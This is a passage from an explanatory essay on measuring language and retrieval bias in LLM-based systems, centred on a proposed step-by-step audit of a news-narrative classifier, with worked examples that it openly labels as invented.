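| Spanish | 0.310 | 0.305 | 0.330 | 0.315 |
| German | 0.285 | 0.323 | 0.350 | 0.319 |

These are averages over six models from 2023 and 2024. The English scores are close to what coin tosses would produce. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below the coin-toss level in nearly every language, so their answers split more evenly than chance would predict. One possible reason is that they favor whichever option comes first. If Sun's program put each version first in exactly half of the ten trials, a model that always chose the first option would score zero and look perfectly balanced.

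Sun acknowledges that the audit can't attribute the differences to language. Within English, posts from Australian forums scored 0.279 and posts from Canadian forums 0.220, a gap almost as large as the one between English and German. A company that tested a model on Canadian posts and then used it in Australia could miss the problem, even though both sets of posts are in English.

### Translating the test automatically

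*Mind the Language Gap* (Buscemi, Lothritz and colleagues, 2025) describes MLA-BiTe, a tool for organisations that need to test a model for bias in languages their staff don't speak. It starts with more than 300 English prompts and templates, each with an expected unbiased answer. One template asks whether one gender is better than another, with gaps for the two genders. GPT-4o translates and paraphrases each template before the program fills the gaps. This keeps the wording the same for every group, so a difference between groups can't come from how one group's sentence was translated.

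GPT-4o sometimes turned a plural template into a singular one, which would have produced ungrammatical questions such as "Is a men better than a women?" The tool now identifies whether the template is singular or plural and includes this in the instructions.

Buscemi and colleagues tested four models in February 2025 on seven subjects, including sexism, racism and politics. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, passing about 75% of the tests. On average, the models did best in English and worst in Luxembourgish. The researchers concluded that models show more bias in languages with less training data.

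The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because a failed test only means the answer differed from the expected one. A model can fail without being biased if it misunderstands a Luxembourgish question. Translation errors may also cause failures. Human translations of the templates existed only in Spanish and Catalan, so the researchers could not check the Luxembourgish versions in the same way. GPT-4o's Catalan result also doesn't fit the pattern, since it was the second best of any model and language. However, GPT-4o may have had an advantage on questions it had translated itself.

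The check on the Spanish and Catalan translations could miss a reversed meaning because it uses cosine similarity, which can be high for opposite claims, as in bbStar's search. If a translation of "Women should not earn less than men" lost the "not", the right answer would change from yes to no while the similarity stayed high. The model would then fail the test for giving a fair answer. Sun's audit used the same embedding model to select search terms, so it may share this weakness.

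The program also discarded answers that it couldn't read. In 14% of the combinations of subject and language, it discarded more than 10% of the answers, mostly on questions about sexism and racism that asked for probabilities in a set format. If a model breaks the format more often in one language, the remaining questions differ from the English ones. A separate problem is that the political questions are mostly about American politics.

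### When a bad translation looks like fairness

A bad translation makes a model look more biased in MLA-BiTe, but it can make a model look less biased in other tests. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) studied a common kind of test that compares the probabilities a model assigns to two continuations. After a sentence about a nurse, for example, the next one could begin with "She was exhausted" or "He was exhausted". A score of 0.5 means the two are equally likely, and a higher score means the stereotypical one is more likely. If a translation blurs the contrast between the two, the score may move towards 0.5, making the model look fairer.

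Kumar ran 362 English items and their machine translations into seven languages through ten open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. The average score in English was 0.536. Every model scored lower in every other language, with the lowest averages in Hindi (0.506) and Swahili (0.505). Most auditors would conclude from these averages alone that the models are less biased in Hindi than in English.

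To measure how much wording alone affects scores, Kumar reworded the English items, mainly by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. Rewording typically changed a model's average score by 0.008. The average drop in Spanish was no larger than that, at 0.007, but the drops of 0.026 in Korean, 0.029 in Swahili and 0.030 in Hindi were clearly too large to be explained by rewording.

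Even a real drop in the average score doesn't mean that a model is fairer, because one item at 0.9 and another at 0.1 average 0.5, just like two items at 0.5. Scores in the other languages were about as far from 0.5 as in English, but on different items. An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording, but at only 0.23 with its score after translation. In Hindi, scores before and after rewording correlated at 0.84, so they aren't just noise. Either the models have learned different associations in Hindi, or translation changed what the items express. Kumar can't tell which, because all ten models read the same translations.

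Obvious translation errors explain part of the drop. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 69% of the translations fully faithful. Those scored 0.018 below English, and the rest scored 0.033 below. One translation turned the name Ebony into the word for the wood. Programming errors can distort results more than translation does. In the public release of one widely used test, the label 0 marks the item that goes against the stereotype. Reading such labels backwards, along with a similar mistake in a second test, erased the English bias from the results and left no reliable difference between languages.

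### Tests that look at what the search returned

Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a whole pipeline, including the search step that the audits above lack. They added a demographic term, such as a race or an age group, to texts whose sentiment a model had to classify. Using 21 terms with 100 English texts gave 2,100 pairs. For each pair, they compared the four comments that the search returned as well as the final answer.

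The number of toxic comments among the four changed in 28.5% of pairs. The sentiment label changed in 18% of pairs with Mistral 7B, 30% with Llama 3.2 3B and 33% with Nemotron 8B. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that bias in the search is the main cause of the changed labels.

The study doesn't establish this. Any extra word changes a query's embedding and may change the top four comments, so the 28.5% needs to be compared with the result for neutral additions such as "tall" or "left-handed". The models' answers were also slightly random, so some labels would probably have changed on a second run with the same text. Terms for race accounted for about half of the changes at both stages, which the researchers take as a sign that the search drives the answers. But the same term was also in the text given to the model and could have affected the answer directly. They could separate the two effects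 by giving the model the altered text with the original four comments, and the original text with the new ones.

They also propose scoring the stability of the search by adding the average distance between the old and new comments to the share of toxicity labels that differ. The idea is useful, but their threshold of 1.31 isn't safe to copy. The paper uses it as the cut-off for both the full score and the distance alone, and it is unlikely to be right for both.

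Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, kept the questions fixed and changed the collection used for retrieval. With each question, the model received ten sentences from a collection that was all stereotypes, all reversed stereotypes or a mixture. The questions describe situations but don't give enough information to answer them. For example, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The score is the percentage of stereotypical answers minus the percentage of answers that go against the stereotype.

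The table shows scores for questions about gender, averaged over the same five models. The English averages are calculated from the published results for each model.

| Questions | No search | Stereotypes | Mixture | Reversed stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.2 | 13.9 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Chinese | 9.0 | 31.8 | 11.4 | −8.3 |
| Japanese | 1.5 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

Only the collection changed within each row, so the retrieved sentences must have caused the differences, even though the prompt warned that they might contain stereotypes. Even the newest model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini from 2025, was affected. Its score on the English questions rose from 2.1 to 9.7 with the stereotyped collection.

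Comparing the rows is riskier. Switching from stereotypes to reversed stereotypes moved the score by 40 points in Chinese, 13 in English and only 7 in Japanese, but part of the apparent safety of Japanese pipelines may come from bad translation. The Chinese and Japanese collections were machine-translated from English, and 16% of a sample of the Japanese sentences had lost their gendered pronouns, compared with 2% in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues note that the missing pronouns made relevant sentences harder to find. The questions also differed, since separate teams had written the Chinese and Japanese sets for their own cultures.

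The share of stereotypes in the search results did not predict how biased the models' answers were. In the mixed English collection, keyword search returned the smallest share of stereotypes of the three search methods, 46%, but led to the highest bias score in four of the five models compared.

Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a similar mismatch with questions that had two correct answers, one man and one woman. The right reply was "both", and they measured how often the system named only the man or only the woman. The search was more likely to find the woman's Wikipedia article on eight of nine topics, yet the system favoured the man on four. An auditor who saw only the search results would have misjudged the direction of the bias on several topics.

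The system favoured men on some topics, such as film, and women on others, such as human rights. Averaging these differences would have hidden the problem, because they nearly cancelled out, to −0.0004. The average absolute difference was 0.0175, or nearly two percentage points per topic. Retraining the reranker separately for each topic roughly halved the absolute difference, but retraining a single reranker for all topics didn't help. The study covers only English.

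*Who Benefits from RAG?* (2026) links these steps by recording whether documents about a group were retrieved, whether they were useful and whether the model used them. Accuracy on questions about a group was usually high when all three measures were high. Checking each step helps explain results like Park and colleagues', where finding the right article wasn't enough.

### What each test can attribute to a cause

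| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Inspects retrieved texts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rennard and colleagues | The debate that the model reads | The statement | No |
| Elbouanani and colleagues | The name | The rest of the sentence | No |
| Sun | The language and the posts | The categories and the scoring | No |
| Buscemi and colleagues | The language and the wording | The intended question | No |
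| Kumar | The language, or only the wording | The intended meaning | No |
| Oliveira and colleagues | One term in the query | The rest of the text and the collection | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | The collection | The questions and the model | Yes |
| Park and colleagues | The topic | The form of the question and the collection | Yes |

Auditors can isolate the effect of changing a name or collection, but not the effect of changing the language, because the wording changes too, and often the culture that the text describes. Kumar's rewording test is an easy way to estimate how much of a gap comes from wording alone, and auditors could add it to the other multilingual audits without new data.

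Of the tests that inspect retrieved texts, only the one by Zhang and colleagues covers more than one language, and each of its searches used a collection in a single language. No published test seems to check whether a small change to a query alters the mix of languages in the results. For example, an English query about the Ukrainian capital can spell it "Kyiv", from Ukrainian, or "Kiev", from Russian. If a collection has news in both Ukrainian and Russian, the spelling might affect which country's reports the model receives, and a test of the final answer alone would not show why the answer changed.

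## An audit of the news system, step by step

Tyagi and colleagues ended their paper with a plan to use adversarial tests to look for bias in bbStar's sentence search and category list, and to try "dynamic crowd-sourced knowledge bases". Nobody seems to have published such an audit of bbStar or a similar news system since. Two papers from September 2026 come closest. Fraile-Hernández and colleagues tried eight ways of wording the category list on the same news data, but their method has no sentence search. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell which web pages in nine languages support pro-Kremlin narratives. They did not test a system that picks sentences.

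The audit below combines methods from these and other papers. The combination is new and nobody has run it, so the results in the worked examples are invented.

### Logging the system as it is

The auditor first runs bbStar unchanged and records what each step passes to the next. For every article, the log should include the sentences as bbStar split them, each sentence's similarity to both queries, the threshold, the full prompt and the explanation. It should include the scores of unselected sentences too, because they show how far each one fell below the threshold. The logging code has to run before bbStar deletes the article from its database.

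The classifier log should include BERT's candidate narratives before GPT-4o filters them. Counting the correct labels missing from those candidates in each language would show whether an English BERT model misses more in Hindi or Russian than in English.

GPT-4o can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Fraile-Hernández and colleagues ran every set-up five times for this reason, and an auditor can do the same. If 4% of answers change between identical runs and 5% change when the labels are reordered, there is very little evidence that label order affects the answers.

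The audit also needs a better outcome measure than BERTScore. In *NarratEX Dataset*, Guimarães, Silvano and colleagues (2025) had five models explain the narrative labels of news articles, many of them from the SemEval material. As a baseline, they copied 80 consecutive tokens from a random place in each article. On the English test articles, the baseline's BERTScore was 0.625, while the models scored between 0.661 and 0.669. On the full Portuguese set, the baseline scored higher than two of the models. When people rated the English explanations from 1 to 5, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 3.90 and Phi-3 averaged 2.63, although their BERTScores were nearly the same, at 0.668 and 0.665.

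A more useful outcome is the verdict, meaning the article's position as described in the explanation. Reviewers decide whether the explanation presents the article as endorsing the claim, disputing it or only reporting it. Other reviewers answer the same question from the whole article, and the audit counts mismatches.

Human reviewers should do this grading, at least for a large sample. In the tests by Tonneau and colleagues, 35% of the pages that GPT-5-nano labelled as supporting a narrative did not support it, and even GPT-5.4 was wrong about 27% of the pages it flagged. The smaller models tended to treat any page on the subject as an endorsement, which is the same mistake the audit is meant to detect in bbStar.

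### One article in five languages

To test whether the search works differently across languages, the auditor translates each article into the other four languages and has native speakers check the translations. Each sentence keeps its number in every version so that the selections are easy to compare. The collection should include articles originally written in each of the five languages, since translated prose may be easier or harder to search than original prose.

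*Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025) is a partial precedent. It analysed the same UN General Assembly speeches in English and Chinese and found much the same overall story about the Iraq War in both. But it compared the general story across 200 speeches, and two searches could lead to the same general story while returning different sentences from each speech.

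A standard measure of agreement between two selections, A and B, is the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of sentences that appear in both selections divided by the number that appear in at least one. It is 1 when the selections are identical and 0 when they share no sentences.

Suppose that in a 20-sentence article, a mayor blames Western sanctions for the closure of the town's glassworks, and later paragraphs report that the factory had already lost its main customer. The label is "Sanctions imposed by Western countries will backfire". Reviewers mark seven sentences as supporting the label, five as contrary and eight as neutral. The search then makes these selections.

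| Version | Selected sentences | Supporting, out of 7 | Contrary, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2, 3, 5, 8, 14, 17 | 5 | 1 |
| Russian | 2, 3, 5, 8, 11, 15 | 6 | 0 |

The selections share four sentences and contain eight different ones in total, so J is 4/8, or 0.5. Two random selections of six sentences from 20 would have an average J of about 0.19. The comparison with chance matters most for short articles, because two selections of six sentences from an article of eight always have a J of at least 0.5.

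As with translated labels, a second, independent translation shows how much of the disagreement comes from wording alone.

The Jaccard index also exaggerates small changes near the cut-off. Suppose a search keeps four of five sentences, and translation swaps the sentences in fourth and fifth place. J drops to 0.6, although the ranking has hardly changed. *MIMO* (2026) uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare the results of one query put in several languages. When two rankings cover the same n items without ties, the formula is:

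ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an item's two ranks. For the swapped pair, ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A low J with a high ρ suggests that the cut-off is too tight, while low values for both suggest that the embedding model represents the two versions differently.

These comparisons cover searches within one article, because that is how bbStar searches. If a newsroom extended the system to search an archive in several languages at once, the auditor would also have to measure language preference. The auditor could use the test by Jang and colleagues, which puts every translation of a passage in one collection.

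### Searching for the opposite claim

Even when the overlap is perfect, every version can omit the same rebuttal. To check for this, the auditor searches each article again with the opposite claim and counts the contrary sentences that the original search missed.

Tonneau and colleagues used similar pairs, writing a slanted and a neutral query for each of 20 narratives. One pair was "Western sanctions are ruining Europe's economy" and "effects of Western sanctions on Europe's economy". Native speakers translated the queries, and the researchers used them to collect pages from four search engines. An audit of bbStar would add a query slanted toward the other side.

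That query needs careful wording. "Sanctions will not backfire" shares nearly all its words with the original label, so it may retrieve nearly the same sentences. A positive statement, such as "Sanctions are weakening Russia while Western economies hold up", is more likely to retrieve contrary ones. But embedding models often fail to separate the two sides of an argument, so people still have to decide which sentences are contrary.

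Suppose the opposite query returns sentences 3, 6, 9, 12 and 17 from the English version of the glassworks article and 2, 6, 9, 12 and 17 from the Russian. This adds three contrary sentences to the English selection and four to the Russian one, so each now has four of the five contrary sentences. Neither search finds sentence 18, "Few people in the town believe him", which mentions neither sanctions nor the economy. The omission can be detected only because reviewers marked that sentence.

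An auditor can also use the markings to measure one-sidedness directly, as the share of supporting sentences that reach the model minus the share of contrary ones. In the original English search, the shares are 71% and 20%, a gap of 51 points. In Russian they are 86% and 0%. A search that ignored which side a sentence was on would have a gap near zero on average.

Retrieval can also miss supporting sentences. In July 2026, *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels* reported that similarity to a narrative's description was unsuitable for finding narratives in Telegram messages, because the messages often only implied the narrative and readers had to infer it from the political context. An article can likewise suggest that sanctions are backfiring without containing a sentence that resembles the label.

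Part of the marking may already exist, because the annotators highlighted the supporting passages. Guimarães and colleagues describe each published entry as an article, its labels and an explanation, so an auditor would probably have to ask them for the highlights. Their collection has no Hindi articles. It also has no Russian articles on climate, because they found none that disputed climate change.

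The contest's articles are a poor source of rebuttals, because the organisers picked articles likely to promote a narrative. The pages in *SWARM* are a useful supplement because only 18% of them support the narrative in question, and the rest include pages that debunk it. They cover all of bbStar's languages except Bulgarian. But the researchers collected them in January 2024 and allow access only for research.

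### Finding out which step changed the verdict

Omitting a sentence matters most when it changes what the reader learns from the explanation. The auditor can test for this by controlling what GPT-4o receives. This table continues the glassworks example, and the correct verdict is that the article disputes the mayor's claim.

| What GPT-4o receives | English version | Russian version |
|---|---|---|
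| The sentences that its own search selected | Disputes | Endorses |
| The sentences that the other version's search selected | Endorses | Disputes |
| Its own selection plus the results of the opposite query | Disputes | Disputes |
| The whole article | Disputes | Disputes |

The second row shows that the search caused the error. The Russian verdict becomes correct when the Russian version contains translations of the six sentences that the English search chose, and the English verdict becomes wrong when the English version contains the Russian search's choices. If the Russian verdict had stayed wrong in every row, the likelier causes would have been the translation, the prompt or GPT-4o's reading of Russian.

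The last two rows change the length of the prompt as well as its balance. As a control, the auditor can add the same number of neutral sentences to the original selection. If that also corrects the verdict, extra context can help even without a rebuttal.

### Swapping the parties

A system might also be more likely to accept a claim about Russia than the same claim about Ukraine. Elbouanani and colleagues tested for this kind of bias with sentences in which the evidence determines the answer, regardless of the name used. For a news system, an auditor could write short passages such as: "The ministry in Moscow said the shipment had arrived. Photographs taken that evening showed an empty dock." The photographs undermine the ministry's claim whether the passage says Moscow or Kyiv.

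The auditor runs both versions and compares the selected sentences and the verdicts. If the selections differ, the name has affected the search. If only the verdicts differ, the cause lies in GPT-4o or its prompt. The auditor counts changes in each direction separately, because a system whose verdicts wrongly favour Moscow ten times and Kyiv ten times is unreliable but not biased towards either.

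The labels have to change along with the passages. The contest's list is lopsided, so for this test the auditor has to add a mirror-image label wherever one is missing, and should report separately how many were missing.

### Changing the category list

Earlier experiments give auditors good reason to vary the definitions and the labels' order and language. In bbStar, though, the label is both the query for the sentence search and part of the prompt. If an auditor translates it into Russian in both places and the verdict changes, either translation could be the cause. To separate the two effects, the auditor can change the label in the query alone and then in the prompt alone. The Jaccard index measures how much the new query changed the selection of sentences, and comparing the verdicts shows the new prompt's effect on the explanation.

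*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for order effects that the audit can reuse. In the study, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters labeled political events using written definitions. Adding examples and rules for difficult cases to the definitions raised the average score from 0.457 to 0.633, but reversing the order of the entries in this fuller guide changed 21.2% of the predictions. Better definitions therefore don't guarantee stable answers, though GPT-4o may be steadier than these models.

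To summarise agreement across the original, reversed and shuffled orders, He and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of answer pairs that agree, and Pₑ is the share expected to agree by chance. An article can have several narratives, so an auditor should calculate kappa for each label as a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a label applies to 10% of articles, and the answers agree 95% of the time. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9² + 0.1²), so kappa is only (0.95 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.72.

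*Codebook LLMs* (2024) offers seven tests of whether a model follows written definitions. Four of the tests need no labelled articles. The easiest is to give the model a definition copied from the list and ask which label it belongs to. A model that fails this test can't be using the definitions properly.

Another test adds a made-up exception to the category's definition, which says the category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant. It also adds the words "And we also support elephants" to the document. The model should reject the label only when both additions are present. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B did poorly. An auditor could use this test to check whether bbStar follows the annotators' real rules, such as the one for choosing between two similar labels about Ukraine and the West.

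Another test replaces label names with codes such as LABEL_1. The test would suit the contest's list, where names like "Overpraising the West" contain a judgement. If the answers change when the definitions stay the same, the names are influencing the model. The codes have to replace every mention of the old names, including those in the instructions and definitions. He and colleagues left some there, and caution that their results therefore don't isolate the effect of familiar names.

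Finally, the auditor should give bbStar wrong labels. Reviewers choose a plausible label that doesn't fit the article, and the auditor counts how often bbStar's explanation justifies it anyway. bbStar was built to justify the label it receives, so it may well do worse on this test than on any other.

### How many articles are enough

The glassworks article can illustrate a fault but can't show how common it is. If a share p of n articles has the fault, the usual 95% margin of error is about:

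1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The contest's classification test has 60 Russian articles and about 100 in each of the other languages, according to Piskorski and colleagues. If half of the Russian explanations have the wrong verdict, the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 63%, a margin of about 13 percentage points. With 100 articles, the margin is about 10 points. A margin of 5 points would take about 385 articles.

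A comparison between languages is even less certain, because both rates have a margin of error. With 60 articles in one language, 100 different articles in another and rates near 50%, a gap of less than 16 points could easily be due to chance.

Translating the same articles into both languages helps, since a difficult article is then difficult in both. Suppose ten of 60 articles get the wrong verdict only in Russian and two only in English. The Russian error rate is then higher by 8/60, or 13 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. With two unrelated sets of 60 articles, the margin would be about 18 points. If neither language were worse, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur about 4% of the time.

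Sentences need different treatment because the 20 in each article share an author and a subject, so 60 articles don't amount to 1,200 independent observations. The bootstrap, which Tonneau and colleagues used for their margins, accounts for this dependence if the auditor resamples whole articles. A program draws 60 articles at random from the 60, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the margin.

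### Correcting for many comparisons

Five languages make ten pairs to compare. If the system treated all five equally and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant difference at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An auditor who also compares 21 narratives, several label orders and a few party swaps is almost certain to find a significant difference by chance.

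The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a result needs a probability below 0.5%, so the ten-to-two split no longer passes. Holm's slightly less strict version compares the smallest probability with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9 and so on, stopping at the first result that fails.

Both corrections make real faults harder to detect, and an audit of 60 articles already has limited statistical power. A better approach is to choose a few main comparisons before looking at the results, such as the share of contrary sentences that reach the model in English and in each of the other four languages. The remaining comparisons can suggest questions for a second audit with new articles.

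The size of an effect matters as well as its statistical significance. The audit by Elbouanani and colleagues was so large that even a negligible difference between older and newer Qwen models (0.054 standard deviations) was statistically significant. An audit with only 60 articles, however, can miss a fault that affects one article in ten.

### What native speakers have to do

Native speakers check the translations, mark the supporting and contrary sentences, and grade the verdicts. The graders should not know which version of the system wrote an explanation.

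Auditing 60 articles in five languages means checking 240 translations, or 4,800 sentences if each article has 20. Marking takes less work, because reviewers mark sentences only in the originals and the marks carry over to the translations. Each version of the system also produces 300 explanations to grade. Reviewers' time will probably cost far more than running the models, so a small team might sensibly start with two languages.

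Reviewers will also disagree. In *SWARM*, a third person had to settle 16% of the cases that two people had labelled. The rate was 25% for the narrative that the Russian economy is stable despite sanctions, but 4% for a crude claim about homosexuals in the Ukrainian army. In 62% of the disputes, the third person decided that the page did not support the narrative. People, like the smaller models, sometimes mistake a mention for an endorsement. Written rules and practice articles would help, and each article should have two reviewers from the start.

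Tonneau and colleagues had their annotators read English translations so that people and models judged the same text. That made sense for comparing the two, but reviewers auditing for language bias should read the original, because an English translation may already have lost the nuance that the search missed.

### Matching remedies to findings

| Finding | Remedy | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| An English query ranks sentences differently in other languages | Translate the labels | Five lists to maintain, and translation may change a label's meaning |
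| Contrary sentences don't reach the model | Search again with the opposite claim | Someone must write an opposite for each of 74 sub-narratives |
| The verdict is right only with the whole article | Drop the sentence search | Longer prompts, and the model may overlook details |
| The order of the labels changes the answer | Average over several orders | Twelve runs per article to rotate the war list fully |
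| The system defends wrong labels | Allow the answer "none of these" | The model may reject correct labels too |
| Important claims fit no category | Let outside contributors extend the list | Moderation, manipulation and changing results |
| Swapping the parties changes the verdict | Require a quotation that supports the verdict, and have a person check it | Slower work, and a quotation can still mislead |

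For ordinary news articles, the first change should be to drop the search. This removes the selection problem in every language and makes the second query unnecessary. The article may not be the longest part of the prompt. When Fraile-Hernández and colleagues put every sub-narrative and its description into one prompt, some of the longer versions of the prompt needed more than the 100 gigabytes of graphics memory available. They reduced the memory needed by having the model identify the topic first. Sentence search makes more sense for long reports or whole archives, where the second query would be worth running.

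The second query returns five sentences even from an article with no opposing view, so GPT-4o might present a weak aside as a serious objection. The prompt should therefore include a note that the article may contain no rebuttal.

If the prompt includes a "none of these" option, the audit needs to measure how many wrong labels and how many right ones the option leads the system to reject. If the system rejects 80% of the wrong labels but also 30% of the right ones, an analyst may prefer to review doubtful cases by hand.

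Tyagi and colleagues don't describe how their crowd-sourced knowledge base would work. It could add claims that Western analysts overlooked, especially if people in India, Brazil or Bulgaria proposed them. It could also reproduce the old imbalance if most contributors wrote in English, and an organised group could add labels that make its opponents look dishonest. Numbering the versions and having people with opposing views review them would reduce those risks.

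Retraining the embedding model, as Kim and colleagues did, is a poor first choice for bbStar because it reduces search accuracy and must be repeated for each new language model.

After any change, the auditor has to repeat all the tests on articles that were not used to choose the remedy. Translated labels may improve the Russian selection but worsen the Hindi one, and a remedy tuned to 60 articles may work only on those 60.

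### Where the audit could mislead

Swapped texts can be implausible. If an article says that Ukraine annexed Crimea from Russia, a model's doubt about the claim reflects correct knowledge. Short passages about invented events avoid this problem, but they are unlike the articles bbStar handles. Elbouanani and colleagues say it is unclear whether a longer text would weaken or strengthen the bias they found in single sentences.

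Translation can change an article's framing even when it keeps every fact, as with "special operation", Russian state media's term for the invasion of Ukraine. Native speakers can flag such cases, but there may be no neutral equivalent. An auditor can report the results with and without the flagged cases.

The choice of comparisons also limits what the audit can find. Tests that swap Russia and Ukraine might show no bias in a system that treats Indian opposition parties unfairly, or that handles climate activists worse in Portuguese than in English. People who know each country's media should help choose the comparisons before the tests begin, and the published audit should list the groups it left out.
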